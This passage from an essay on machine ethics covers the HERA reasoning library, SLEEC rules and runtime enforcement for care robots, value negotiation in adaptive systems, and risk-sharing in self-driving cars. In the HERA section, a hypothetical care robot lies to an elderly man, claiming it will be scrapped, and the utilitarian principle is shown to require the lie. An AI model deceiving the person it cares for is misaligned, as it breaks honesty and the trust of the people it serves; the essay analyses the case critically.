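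Hooker and Kim instead derive rules from requirements of consistency. An agent must be able to act on its reasons even if everyone with the same reasons acted likewise, and it must not interfere with other people's ethical plans of action. In the case of the patient who refuses a medicine that would only add comfort, they reject the Andersons' assumption that notifying the overseer violates the patient's autonomy, because notifying doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. If the patient would lose privileges as a result, the robot may notify the overseer only if the patient gave informed consent beforehand. The consent rule is sensible, and an engineer could program it directly. But the claim that reporting someone against their wishes leaves their autonomy intact depends on a narrow definition of autonomy that many patients would reject, so the approach still requires a disputed judgment,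 now about how to define autonomy.

### HERA: one model, several theories

Lindner and colleagues wrote HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", as a software library that other robot builders can use. They give three reasons for including several moral theories. An action that passes more than one is likely to be acceptable to more people, a robot can hesitate and ask for advice when the theories disagree, and designers can give different robots different moral outlooks.

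HERA represents a situation as a causal agency model, written (*A*, *C*, *F*, *I*, *u*, *W*):

- *A* is the set of possible actions and *C* the set of possible consequences, each of them true or false.
- *F* is a set of equations that determine which consequences follow from which actions and from each other.
- *I* lists what the agent intends by each action.
- *u* gives each action and consequence a whole number for how good or bad it is.
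- *W* is the set of options, in each of which the agent performs exactly one action.

In one example, a robot cares for an elderly man, Mr. Smith, who will not exercise or eat well. The robot could tell him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. In the model, the lie causes a false belief, the belief motivates him, the motivation gets him to exercise, and exercise makes him healthy. The model assigns a value of −1 to the false belief, 5 to good health and −5 to poor health. The robot intends only the lie and his health.

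The library's principles are formulas that the program checks against such a model. In the utilitarian one, cons(*w*) stands for everything that is true or false as a result of option *w*:

*w* is permissible if and only if *u*(cons(*w*)) ≥ *u*(cons(*w*′)) for every available option *w*′

Lying is worth −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining −5, so the robot must lie.

The Pareto principle permits any option that no other option dominates. Option *w*₀ dominates *w*₁ if it keeps all of *w*₁'s good consequences, adds no bad ones, and is better in at least one respect:

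good(*w*₁) ⊆ good(*w*₀) and bad(*w*₀) ⊆ bad(*w*₁), with at least one of the two inclusions strict

Lying adds a false belief and refraining gives up health. Neither dominates, so the robot may do either.

The third is the principle of double effect, the doctrine that stopped the smart home from evacuating its residents. HERA permits an action *a* only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The act itself is good or neutral: *u*(*a*) ≥ 0.
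2. The agent intends nothing bad: if it intends *c*, then *u*(*c*) ≥ 0.
3. It intends something good: for at least one intended *c*, *u*(*c*) > 0.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: there are no *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ such that *c*ᵢ causes *c*ⱼ, *u*(*c*ᵢ) < 0 and *u*(*c*ⱼ) > 0.
5. The action's direct consequences are good overall: their total utility is above 0.

Here, one thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Mr. Smith would not have become healthy without forming the false belief, so the lie fails the fourth condition.

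| Principle | Lie to Mr. Smith | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Not applicable |

The last cell has no verdict because, in Lindner and colleagues' model, refraining has no direct consequences to assess under the principle.

The definition of a cause matters as much as the choice of theory. In another example, an overloaded boat will sink and drown all four people in it unless the crew throws the biggest one overboard. HERA permits this under double effect, though one would expect the principle to forbid it. By the library's definition, throwing the victim into the sea does not cause his death, because he would have drowned anyway. Philosophers have more elaborate definitions of causation for such cases, but Lindner and colleagues chose not to use them.

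They installed the library in a robot called IMMANUEL, which discusses dilemmas with people and explains its verdicts, for instance by telling someone that a lie would use a bad means. Their experiments suggest that some people find such conversations useful for becoming aware of their own moral views. This supports using HERA as a discussion partner, but it doesn't show that a robot could build the right model of Mr. Smith's living room, because people still have to write the models by hand. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* describes the underlying difficulty, the frame problem, as sorting relevant from irrelevant information. In HERA, the person who writes the model does this sorting in advance.

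### Uncertain values, outcomes and theories

HERA can represent a robot that doesn't know what people value. The robot keeps several causal agency models, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes people's reactions. Lindner and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately absurd problem in which a robot can bake a cake or kill three people and doesn't know whether either is good. It starts with four models, each assigned a probability of 0.25. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and that these probabilities are reversed for condemnation. It then updates the models' probabilities after observing one person praise a cake and someone condemn a killing.

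| Model | At first | After the praise | After the condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Only cake good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Only killing good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Both good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot calculates the probability that an action is permissible under a given theory by adding up the probabilities of the models in which the theory permits it. The utilitarian principle permits baking in the first two models, so the probability for baking is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. For killing, it is 0.20. Under the Pareto principle, the probabilities are 0.96 for baking and 0.36 for killing.

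A robot should not kill three people on a 36% chance that doing so is permissible, but the measure gives no reason for extra caution because it reflects only how likely an action is to be wrong, not how wrong it would be. The models already include values for the outcomes, with deaths worth 3 or −3 and a cake 1 or −1. With the final probabilities, the expected value of killing is −1.8 and that of baking is 0.6.

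Uncertainty about outcomes is harder for HERA, and Lindner and colleagues leave it to future work. Their equations have no probabilities, so the lie to Mr. Smith always works. If it instead works with probability *q*, and he stays unhealthy otherwise, lying is worth 10*q* − 6 on average and refraining is worth −5, so a utilitarian robot should lie whenever *q* is above 0.1. It would then lie even with a one-in-nine chance of success, which makes it much less attractive than the robot in the original example.

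The library also has no rule for choosing which theory should govern. Asking a human is reasonable when there is time, but the obvious person to ask is Mr. Smith, and asking him would reveal the lie. Designers could assign each theory a probability and weight its verdict accordingly. They would then need a common scale for how serious a wrong is under each theory, but HERA's principles return only "permitted" or "forbidden". A robot that did only what every theory permits would avoid the problem, but it would sometimes have no option left.

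Chen, Arkin and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*. They too start from the lack of agreement on a correct moral theory, and their robot draws on cases from several ethical frameworks. Cases seem the better starting point for a care robot, because people who disagree about theories often agree about what to do when a patient refuses a pill. A library of theories is more useful for finding situations where people are likely to disagree about what to do. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which people found dilemmas difficult exactly when the utilitarian and Pareto principles conflicted.

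### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins think researchers have given no good reason to build artificial moral agents, which in this debate are mainly machines that make explicit moral decisions. In a 2018 article, they criticise six reasons for building them: such agents are inevitable, they would prevent harm, the public needs them to trust machines, they would prevent immoral use, they would reason better than people, and building them would teach us about morality. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) presents replies from eight researchers, including the Andersons and Alan Winfield, who often disagree with one another.

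Van Wynsberghe and Robbins deny that explicit moral agents are inevitable, and they distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is having a heart attack, is in such a situation, but a human operator makes the decision. Designers can therefore keep moral roles for people. Fabio Fossa replies that this works only because Corti is not autonomous. If a task requires moral judgment from a person, then automating the whole task hands that judgment to the machine. He says society can forbid the automation, ignore its moral side or build machines that take account of it, and he prefers the last option for cars. Winfield agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins on this point and also denies that explicit moral agents are inevitable.

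Van Wynsberghe and Robbins present a dilemma. If the aim is only to prevent injury, this is a safety problem that engineers can handle through ordinary safe design. If the aim is real care for people, only a human can provide it. The Andersons answer that ethics requires more than preventing harm but does not require having feelings. For example, a robot looking after a small child might rightly push the child over, causing a minor injury, to stop the child from running in front of a car. In their view, a robot must recognise people's feelings, and designers should not trick vulnerable people into believing that it has feelings of its own.

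Adam Poulsen suggests a compromise in which care robots make explicit moral decisions, but only within limits already set by their safe design. An automated wheelchair, for example, could respect an impatient user's independence by letting them take over the steering, but lock the controls again whenever a collision is near. In Poulsen's study with 102 participants, a care robot that adapted to its user's values proved acceptable and usable. The study does not show that the robot prevents psychological harm, which Poulsen hopes it will do.

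Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, concedes that today's care robots can get all the ethics they need from fixed rules of the form "if the facts are *p*, do *x*". The Andersons' robot supports this. Its ten yes-or-no perceptions allow at most 1,024 situations, so engineers could work out the best action for each one in advance and store the answers in a table. The robot would behave identically without reasoning about duties, and people could inspect every entry. An explicit principle would still make it easier to explain a choice or to revise many choices at once, and it becomes more useful as the number of situations grows. For a robot this simple, however, van Wynsberghe and Robbins seem to be right that careful design is enough.

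They also conclude that "the development of commercially available AMAs should not proceed further". Winfield called this premature in 2019, because commercial development had not begun. If such machines ever became practical, Winfield would want a public consultation first and stricter oversight than for ordinary robots.

Companies that sell companion robots still have to make moral choices about them. Intuition Robotics makes a companion robot for older people living alone, and Berlinger et al. (2026) analyse a document in which its staff set out ethical guidance for their own product development. Two of the paper's authors helped to write the company's documents, so the paper is partly an insider's account. The guidance is addressed to the people who design the robot, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins want moral responsibility to stay with such people.

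## A care robot held to social, legal and ethical rules while it runs

Simple fixed rules, which Alejandro Rosas thought were enough for today's care robots, still need exceptions. A robot that opens the curtains whenever someone asks will eventually open them while that person is undressed. A SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural) rule therefore has a default response followed by a list of exceptions, each usually with its own response.

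De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules for a robot in a rehabilitation centre. They also built SLEEC@run.time, a program that monitors the robot as it works and changes its behaviour to comply with the rules, a method called runtime enforcement. In all 750 simulated cases, the program selected the response that the rules require. But one of the rules requires the robot to show the next exercise to a patient who has finished the previous one and has physical problems.

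### From a principle to a rule

The method for writing such rules comes from *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022). Its example is a robot that helps a person get dressed at home, and it has five stages:

1. People with a stake in the robot, such as users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers, list the principles that matter in its setting. Here these include autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm.
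2. They choose a practical stand-in for each principle and match it to something the robot can do. Following instructions stands in for autonomy, and the robot understands speech and controls the curtains. The first draft is therefore "when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, open them".
3. They look for principles that the draft puts at risk. Open curtains may expose the user, so privacy is a concern.
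4. They decide which principle matters more in this setting and write an exception. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.
5. They label the rule as social, legal and so on, judge its effect on each principle, and return to stage 3 with the new version.

On the second pass they notice that a refusal may upset the user, so they add another exception. If the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all.

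Like the Andersons, Townsend and colleagues start from Ross's unranked duties, but here people write each trade-off as a sentence that a carer can read and dispute. Some are easy to dispute. Under one sample rule, the robot closes the curtains before dressing someone unless they are on the third floor or above, but people in a tower block opposite could still see in.

The method can't produce a complete list of exceptions, and Townsend and colleagues don't expect it to. They stop when another round would no longer increase anyone's confidence in the rule. They also accept that discussion won't resolve every moral conflict, but argue that consulting the people affected still makes the result more legitimate. That seems right, but the outcome also depends on which options the group thinks of. A human carer might offer the distressed user a dressing gown before opening the curtains, but the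 robot can do this only if somebody writes it into the rule.

### Finding rules that clash

Rules that look sensible one at a time can be impossible to obey together. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, show how software finds such problems before a robot goes into use. Their example is a home robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help in an emergency. Two of its rules are:

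- R2: When the smoke detector sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

One toolkit, SLEEC-TK, translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for events and their timing. A model checker then compares the rules in pairs and searches for a sequence of events in which the robot cannot obey both. If a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke detector sounds one minute later, R2 requires a call by minute 3 but R3 forbids one until minute 4. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening R3's ban to 1 minute. Even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, the robot then has from minute 1 to minute 2 to make the call.

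A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the full set of rules into first-order logic. The designers also state what the robot must remain able to do and what it must never do, and the tool checks whether the rules are too strict or too weak for these aims. In the example, it finds that the robot can never call for help for an unconscious person, because that person can't assent. The solution is to require assent only when the person is responsive. The robot then needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

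The first repair creates a problem that neither check would detect. R3 is meant to respect a refusal, but in the new version the ban ends after one minute whether or not there is a fire. The rule then no longer stops the robot from calling an ambulance for someone who has clearly refused one. A ban that ended only when the smoke detector sounded would remove the clash and protect the refusal for longer, if the rule language can express it.

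Engineers can also check a robot's design against the rules. In one design, the robot had to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker returned a sequence in which a person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients. The call came after five clock ticks, but R3 allows only four minutes.

### The rehabilitation robot and its control loop

The robot in SLEEC@run.time looks after patients with diabetes who are on a strict diet and exercise programme. It shows exercises on a screen, counts repetitions with a camera, reminds patients about meals, and receives heart rate, activity and glucose trends from a smartwatch. Its nine rules cover the start of a training session, the training itself, mealtimes, and requests for food or personal data at any hour. Rule S4, for example, applies when a patient asks for food outside mealtimes. The robot explains why the patient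 can't eat now, but if the patient's glucose is low, it instead gives an approved snack and informs the nurse.

The enforcement program is separate from the robot's ordinary software and controls it through a loop that engineers call MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. When a patient with low glucose asks for food, the loop runs as follows:

1. Monitor: the program collects data from the robot and converts them into the conditions used in the rules. A glucose reading becomes "low glucose: true". In the same way, a room temperature of 26 °C or more becomes "too warm: true".
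2. Analyse: a formal model of the rules works out which rule applies and whether an exception holds.
3. Plan: the same model returns the obligations, which are to give the snack and to inform the nurse.
4. Execute: the program translates the obligations into tasks and sends them to the robot's behaviour manager, which gives them priority over tasks it had already planned.

The shared knowledge includes the current conditions, the outstanding obligations, and tables that match both to the robot's sensors and abilities. This loop starts from a condition in the robot's surroundings and can require an action the robot had not planned, whereas Arkin's ethical governor reviewed proposed actions.

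The model of the rules is an abstract state machine. At each step, such a machine checks a set of conditions and makes all the resulting changes at once. De Sanctis and colleagues wrote a template that converts any SLEEC rule into this form. For a rule with a trigger C₀, a default response O₀ and two exceptions, the template reads:

- if C₀ and not C₁, then O₀
- otherwise, if C₀ and C₁ and not C₂, then O₁
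- otherwise, if C₀ and C₁ and C₂, then O₂

Only one line of the template can apply at a time, so a rule never contradicts itself. But the machine runs all the rules in parallel, so one could require the robot to open a door while another requires it to close it. The researchers state combinations that must never occur and look for them in random simulations. They also check for rules that can never apply.

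The rules are in a separate file on a separate server, so engineers can upload a new version without stopping the robot or rewriting its other software.

### Three regions of moral states

De Sanctis and colleagues describe the purpose of enforcement with an "ethics state space". This is the set of all states that the robot and its surroundings can be in, described only by their morally relevant features. They divide it into three regions:

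- In the ethics-respectful region, no rule applies, so the robot has no outstanding obligation.
- In the ethics-critical region, at least one rule applies, but the robot can return to the respectful region by carrying out its obligations.
- In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way back. This happens if it has no rules, if the rules don't cover the situation, or if it fails to do what they require.

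A system is "ethics enforceable" if, after any change, there are obligations that lead it back to the respectful region.

The names of the regions sound more dramatic than their definitions. Rule S1 applies whenever a patient is ready to train, so even a patient in good health and good spirits puts the robot in the critical region until it has said hello and started the session. More seriously, the definition of the respectful region assumes that the rules are complete. If they have a gap, the program can't distinguish a state in which all is well from one that nobody thought of. It also can't detect a rule that gives the wrong response, because carrying out that response returns the robot to the region that counts as respectful.

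### Rule S2 and the patient with a sore knee

Rule S2 applies during training, when the patient is not exercising. By default, the robot waits one minute and then shows the next exercise. The rule lists three exceptions:

- C₁: If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, encourage the patient.
- C₂: If the robot has already encouraged the patient, ask on the screen how to proceed.
- C₃: If the patient has physical problems resulting from the exercises, say that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

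How the exceptions combine depends on the meaning of "unless". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) sets out the logic that SLEEC@run.time uses. In it, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues argue that "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means only that she attends if she is not in Rome. It leaves open what she does in Rome, so one could add without contradiction that she may join remotely. The words "in which case" introduce what happens when the exception holds.

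In a chain of exceptions, they treat each one as an exception to the one before it. An exception therefore counts only if the trigger and all the earlier exceptions are true. With O₀ to O₃ as the four responses, S2 becomes:

(C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀) ∧ (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁) ∧ (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ ¬C₃ → O₂) ∧ (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ → O₃)

The table gives the result for every combination when C₀ is true.

| Too few repetitions (C₁) | Already encouraged (C₂) | Physical problems (C₃) | What the robot must do |
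|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask on the screen how to proceed |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |

Suppose a patient has to do ten squats and stops after six. The designers meant the rule to make the robot encourage her and, if she still doesn't continue, ask on the screen what she would like to do. If she answers that her knee hurts, the robot should suspend the session and alert the nurse.

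Suppose she does all ten squats and her knee hurts afterwards. C₁ is false, so the first line of the table applies. After a minute's rest the robot shows her the next exercise, even if it has correctly registered the pain. If she instead stops after six squats because of the pain, the robot first encourages her to do the other four. Physical problems can occur with four combinations of the first two exceptions, and the robot alerts the nurse in only one.

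De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot responds in proportion. Encouraging the patient first lets it distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem and avoid needless interruptions. They acknowledge that severe physical problems need different treatment, and say that the robot's default mission logic handles these, outside the SLEEC rules.

Keeping emergencies out of the rules is reasonable, because a patient who collapses should not have to wait while the software works through a chain of exceptions. But this doesn't cover the sore knee, which is a good reason not to start the next exercise even though it isn't an emergency. The mission logic and the enforcement program could also conflict. If the mission logic pauses the session and the enforcement program then sends the task "show the next exercise", the enforced task normally has priority. Engineers would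 have to make sure that a safety pause overrides it.

The same English sentence can also be interpreted using a different logic. In the rule language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the outermost true exception determines the response. Under that reading, S2 would suspend the session and alert the nurse whenever the patient has physical problems, however many squats she has done. A nurse who read the rule aloud would probably expect this too. People who agree on a rule's wording may therefore have approved different behaviour, and they will not find out unless someone shows them a table like the one above.

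The designers could get the same result without changing the logic by adding "or the patient has physical problems" to the first two exceptions. All three exceptions would then be true for any patient in pain, and nothing would change for other patients. The nurse would get more calls, so the designers would also have to decide how much pain counts as a problem.

Rule S5, for mealtimes, has a similar gap. If a patient isn't ready to eat, the robot gives a reminder. The exceptions, in order, are for a patient who is asleep, in REM sleep, or at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). Under the chained logic, the hypoglycaemia exception applies only if the patient is asleep and in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at risk gets a useful reminder to eat, but the robot doesn't alert the nurse.

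### What the tests covered

The researchers first interviewed four experts, asking whether each rule was correct and effective and had the right principles and labels, and whether any rules were missing. The experts found the rules generally clear and correct, and suggested several changes. One suggestion led to rule S2a, under which the robot encourages a patient who complains of tiredness during an exercise, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence. The experts disagreed about rule S3, which stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought this protected the patient's autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement, and the researchers adopted that view.

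All four experts were academics in computer science and related areas who had published on SLEEC rules. They were well qualified to judge the form of the rules, but less qualified to judge what a nurse or a patient with diabetes would want. The method of Townsend and colleagues calls for consulting such people. The interviews also left at least one error in the rules. Under the last exception in S1 as printed, the robot should do nothing if it has not asked permission to keep the door open, so it would never ask. The opposite was probably intended.

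For the main test, the team generated 750 cases by giving random values to the conditions in the nine rules. They worked out the expected obligations for each case from the logic of the rules, and the program returned the same obligations in all 750 cases.

This is good evidence that the program applies the rules as written. It can't show that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules. For example, when the patient has finished the repetitions and has physical problems, the program passes the test by showing the next exercise.

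The test also left out the robot's perception. A program on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, directly set each condition, such as "physical problems", to true or false. The researchers chose this robot partly to keep its sensors from influencing the simulated conditions. In a rehabilitation centre, the robot would have to infer physical problems from what the patient says, how she moves or what her watch records, and any of these could be misleading. If the watch misses a fall in glucose, rule S4 makes the robot refuse food to a patient who urgently needs it.

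Some conditions are hard to express as true or false. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) applies fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be true to a degree, to the healthcare robot of Townsend and colleagues. A robot could then treat mild discomfort and sharp pain differently. Designers would still have to choose the degree at which the robot calls the nurse, and a graded condition is no more accurate than the sensor readings it is based on.

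Conditions also go out of date at different speeds. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a person's consent may hold for days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second. Engineers therefore have to decide how often the robot should recheck each condition. Patients would find it unbearable to be asked for consent in every cycle, but if the robot asked only once a month, it might act on a wish that the patient no longer has.

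The program was fast enough. After a change in conditions, it took 76.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 104, to get the obligation to the robot. The model of the rules accounted for only 1.68 milliseconds of the average, and passing messages and updating records took most of the rest. These times don't include perception, such as recognising speech.

To test how the delay grows with the number of rules, the team also generated 110 artificial rule sets and ran 50 cases on each. The sets had 10 to 60 rules, with 2 to 20 clauses per rule, counting the default as a clause. The time the model needed grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, and stayed below 300 milliseconds for about half of the rule sets. The largest set of SLEEC rules the researchers found in the literature, for a car, has 39 rules, and a set of similar size took 15 milliseconds.

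These results are consistent with a proof by Troquard and colleagues that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every set of rules. The hard cases require considering all possible combinations of conditions, but the robot already has a value for each condition, so it only has to look up which line of each rule applies.

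Finally, the researchers ran rule S2 on ARI, a humanoid robot with a screen on its chest. The robot displayed an exercise and, when the conditions required it, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. This was a proof of concept, not a study with patients. The version on ARI did not yet implement time limits, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest in S2.

### The cost of watching people

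A robot must collect information about people to follow rules about them. The rehabilitation robot needs a patient's heart rate, glucose level and stage of sleep. Rule S3 limits whom the robot may share this information with, but none of the nine rules lets a patient refuse to have it collected.

*Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in a factory. A system tracks workers and warns them when they enter an area where robots are operating. Workers may want to withdraw their consent to tracking, while managers may want to know who caused an accident. The framework requires designers to write down these values, find the conflicts between them and rank them before specifying the system. In the example, safety comes first and workers can't opt out, although the designers might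 still discuss how often the system should record workers' positions.

Such a decision is at least visible, and workers can object to it before anyone installs the system. It also applies to everyone in the same way until someone redesigns the system.

### Preferences that differ and change

Two of the rehabilitation robot's rules allow for personal preferences. The robot closes the door for a patient who cares about privacy, and doesn't encourage one who prefers to exercise in silence. The rules are fixed and include these preferences as conditions, so this approach works for any preference the designers foresaw.

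Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that designers can't foresee enough moral preferences. These preferences differ between people, change over time and conflict, so a system should learn and revise them while it operates. Gianluca Filippone, a co-author, also worked on SLEEC@run.time.

The approach uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of the limits set by law, regulation and safety requirements, which a system should never negotiate. Soft ethics concerns the choices that remain within these limits. Several of these may be defensible, so the system may negotiate about which to make.

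Their example is an environmental monitoring drone that adjusts its route, sensors and data collection to balance accuracy, battery use, disturbance to wildlife and nearby residents' privacy. Aviation rules fall under hard ethics, while soft ethics covers how much disturbance to accept for better data. That may depend on the season, the place and the mood of the community. A flight path that bothers nobody in winter may disturb nesting birds in spring or pass over a village during a festival.

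Suppose the drone has four possible plans. The first is illegal because it breaks a height limit. The second is to fly every day, which gives excellent data but disturbs the birds and the village. The third is to fly once a week and blur any people in the images. The fourth is the same as the third but without blurring, which is worse for privacy and no better for anything else. That leaves the second and third plans. Someone must decide how much the data are worth compared with the birds and the villagers' privacy before any calculation can rank them.

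Autili and colleagues call part of the difficulty "ethical uncertainty". Ordinary requirements can be uncertain because they are incomplete, but a moral requirement such as "respect the villagers' privacy" can remain uncertain even when it is written down, because it has more than one legitimate interpretation. They conclude that designers should specify how the system acquires, updates and enforces preferences and detects conflicts, rather than one fixed moral configuration.

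Autili and colleagues want the system to negotiate when people disagree. Existing automated negotiation programs mostly bargain over prices, where everyone can compare offers in money. A moral negotiation would have to keep privacy, fairness and environmental protection separate instead of converting them into one number. It would also have to include people who are affected by the system but never use it. The procedure itself involves moral choices about who takes part, who represents those who don't, and what each side learns.

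The paper sets out research questions and explicitly doesn't propose a concrete solution. One question is how a system can learn from feedback without letting people manipulate it. Even without manipulation, if the drone reduces its flights wherever people complain, it may move them from a village with an active residents' association to one where nobody knows how to complain, though each adjustment would look like respect for local preferences.

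### Adaptability against assurance

A system that learns preferences while it runs is harder to check in advance. The tools that found the clash between the smoke alarm and the refused help need a fixed set of rules, and a proof no longer applies once the robot changes its rules. Calinescu and colleagues list this as an open problem, because nobody has yet shown how a system can adapt to new norms in operation and keep the formal guarantees from its development.

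Predictability also matters to the people who live with the machine. A nurse who knows the rules can tell a patient what the robot will do and notice when it does something else. This is harder if the robot has changed its rules overnight after talking with the patient's daughter.

However, the quality of fixed rules depends on how well their authors know the people involved. Patients in a rehabilitation centre differ in how they want the robot to address, encourage and wake them, and four computer scientists can't know all of this in advance. A wrong rule about waking someone matters much more over three months than on a single morning.

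A reasonable compromise for a care robot is to let the patient's preferences change only among options that engineers have already checked. For example, ten yes-or-no preferences give 1,024 versions of the rules, and software could check each one before the robot goes into use. The patient could then change any setting at any time without invalidating the checks. This covers less than Autili and colleagues want, because it can't handle a preference that nobody foresaw. People would have to revise the rules for such a preference, check them again and upload the new version. SLEEC@run.time already supports the upload.

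This compromise is less adequate for the drone, because its problem is a conflict between groups rather than one person's choice of settings. Autili and colleagues want the drone to record the preferences, legal limits and circumstances behind each decision, whatever procedure it uses, so that a regulator can check that it stayed within the law.

### Systems that adapt or negotiate

Some working programs already handle a small part of the problem. Troquard and colleagues wrote one for the queue in a public office. Visitors can agree in advance to give up their turn to someone with a certain disability, and visitors with that disability can say that they would accept. In their example, Ana has number 3, Bob has number 4 and Luc, who is blind, has number 5. Ana has agreed to let blind people go first and Luc has asked for priority, so the program calls Luc and thanks Ana. If Luc had not asked,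 it would have called Ana.

The program only finds people whose wishes already fit together, so no one bargains. If Ana and Luc exchange numbers, Bob's place doesn't change, so nobody needs to ask him. Most conflicts over a shared robot or drone are harder because one person's gain is a loss for someone who has not agreed to it.

De Sanctis and colleagues discuss related work by Bennaceur and colleagues, *values@runtime*, which uses the same kind of control loop to compare people's decisions with their personal values. Its demonstration is a shopping basket that detects mismatches and makes recommendations. The shopper still decides, so a mistaken inference about their values leads only to bad advice. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that their own program could let a patient negotiate an obligation or how the robot carries it out, but they have not built this.

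Research on service robots has come closer to real negotiation. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes an earlier approach in which robots negotiate over their users' ethical preferences when both need the same resource, such as a lift, to decide which user gets priority. The approach works only for two users at a time, and the 2026 paper calls for methods that can handle more. Repeating the negotiation for every pair would not always produce an answer, since the first user might get priority over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

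## Self-driving cars that share out risk

A self-driving car has no time to negotiate with a cyclist over how much room to leave, so its makers have to settle such questions in advance. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a group of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others appointed by the transport minister, published 20 rules to guide them.

### What the German rules settle and leave open

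Rule 7 puts human life first, so when danger is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or harm to animals if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save others. Under the same rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not.

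The commission knew that rule 7 was too simple, because damage to property can hurt people later, for instance if a road tanker spills its oil or a city loses its power grid. The commission kept the rule because cars could not yet predict such consequences, so a rule that accounted for them seemed unworkable.

The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should count. Rule 9 says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so vaccination is in everyone's interest. Similarly, makers may program cars to minimise injuries if this lowers the risk to every road user equally. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some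 of them. Rule 8 says that nobody can program a genuine choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. According to Geisslinger's *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), it also prohibits giving people different weight based on personal characteristics and bars manufacturers from ranking the lives of people outside the car below those of people inside.

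### From a path to a risk for each person

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned such principles into a program that chooses a car's path. It works with the risk to each road user, defined as:

*R* = *p* × *H*

Here *p* is the probability of a collision involving that person, and *H* is the harm the person would probably suffer in it, from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible).

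Ten times a second, the planner generates many possible paths for the next two seconds. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The planner uses these estimates to calculate *p* at every point on every path. A person's risk on a path is the highest value of *p* × *H* along that path.

To estimate harm, the planner first works out how much a collision would change each party's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is:

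Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2 *v*_A *v*_B cos α)

The *m*s are masses, the *v*s are speeds, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist and bicycle with a combined mass of 100 kg, the cyclist's velocity changes by 94% of their relative speed and the car's by 6%. A formula fitted to US crash data converts this change into the probability of a serious injury, which is used as *H*. The formula has separate versions for vehicle occupants and for unprotected people such as pedestrians. The model does not account for property damage or any personal characteristics.

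### Four principles and a cap

The planner gives every path a cost and takes the cheapest. Four terms make up the cost of risk, where *n* is the number of road users:

- Total risk: *J*_B = (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*.
- Equal treatment: *J*_E is the average difference in risk, |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|, over all pairs of road users.
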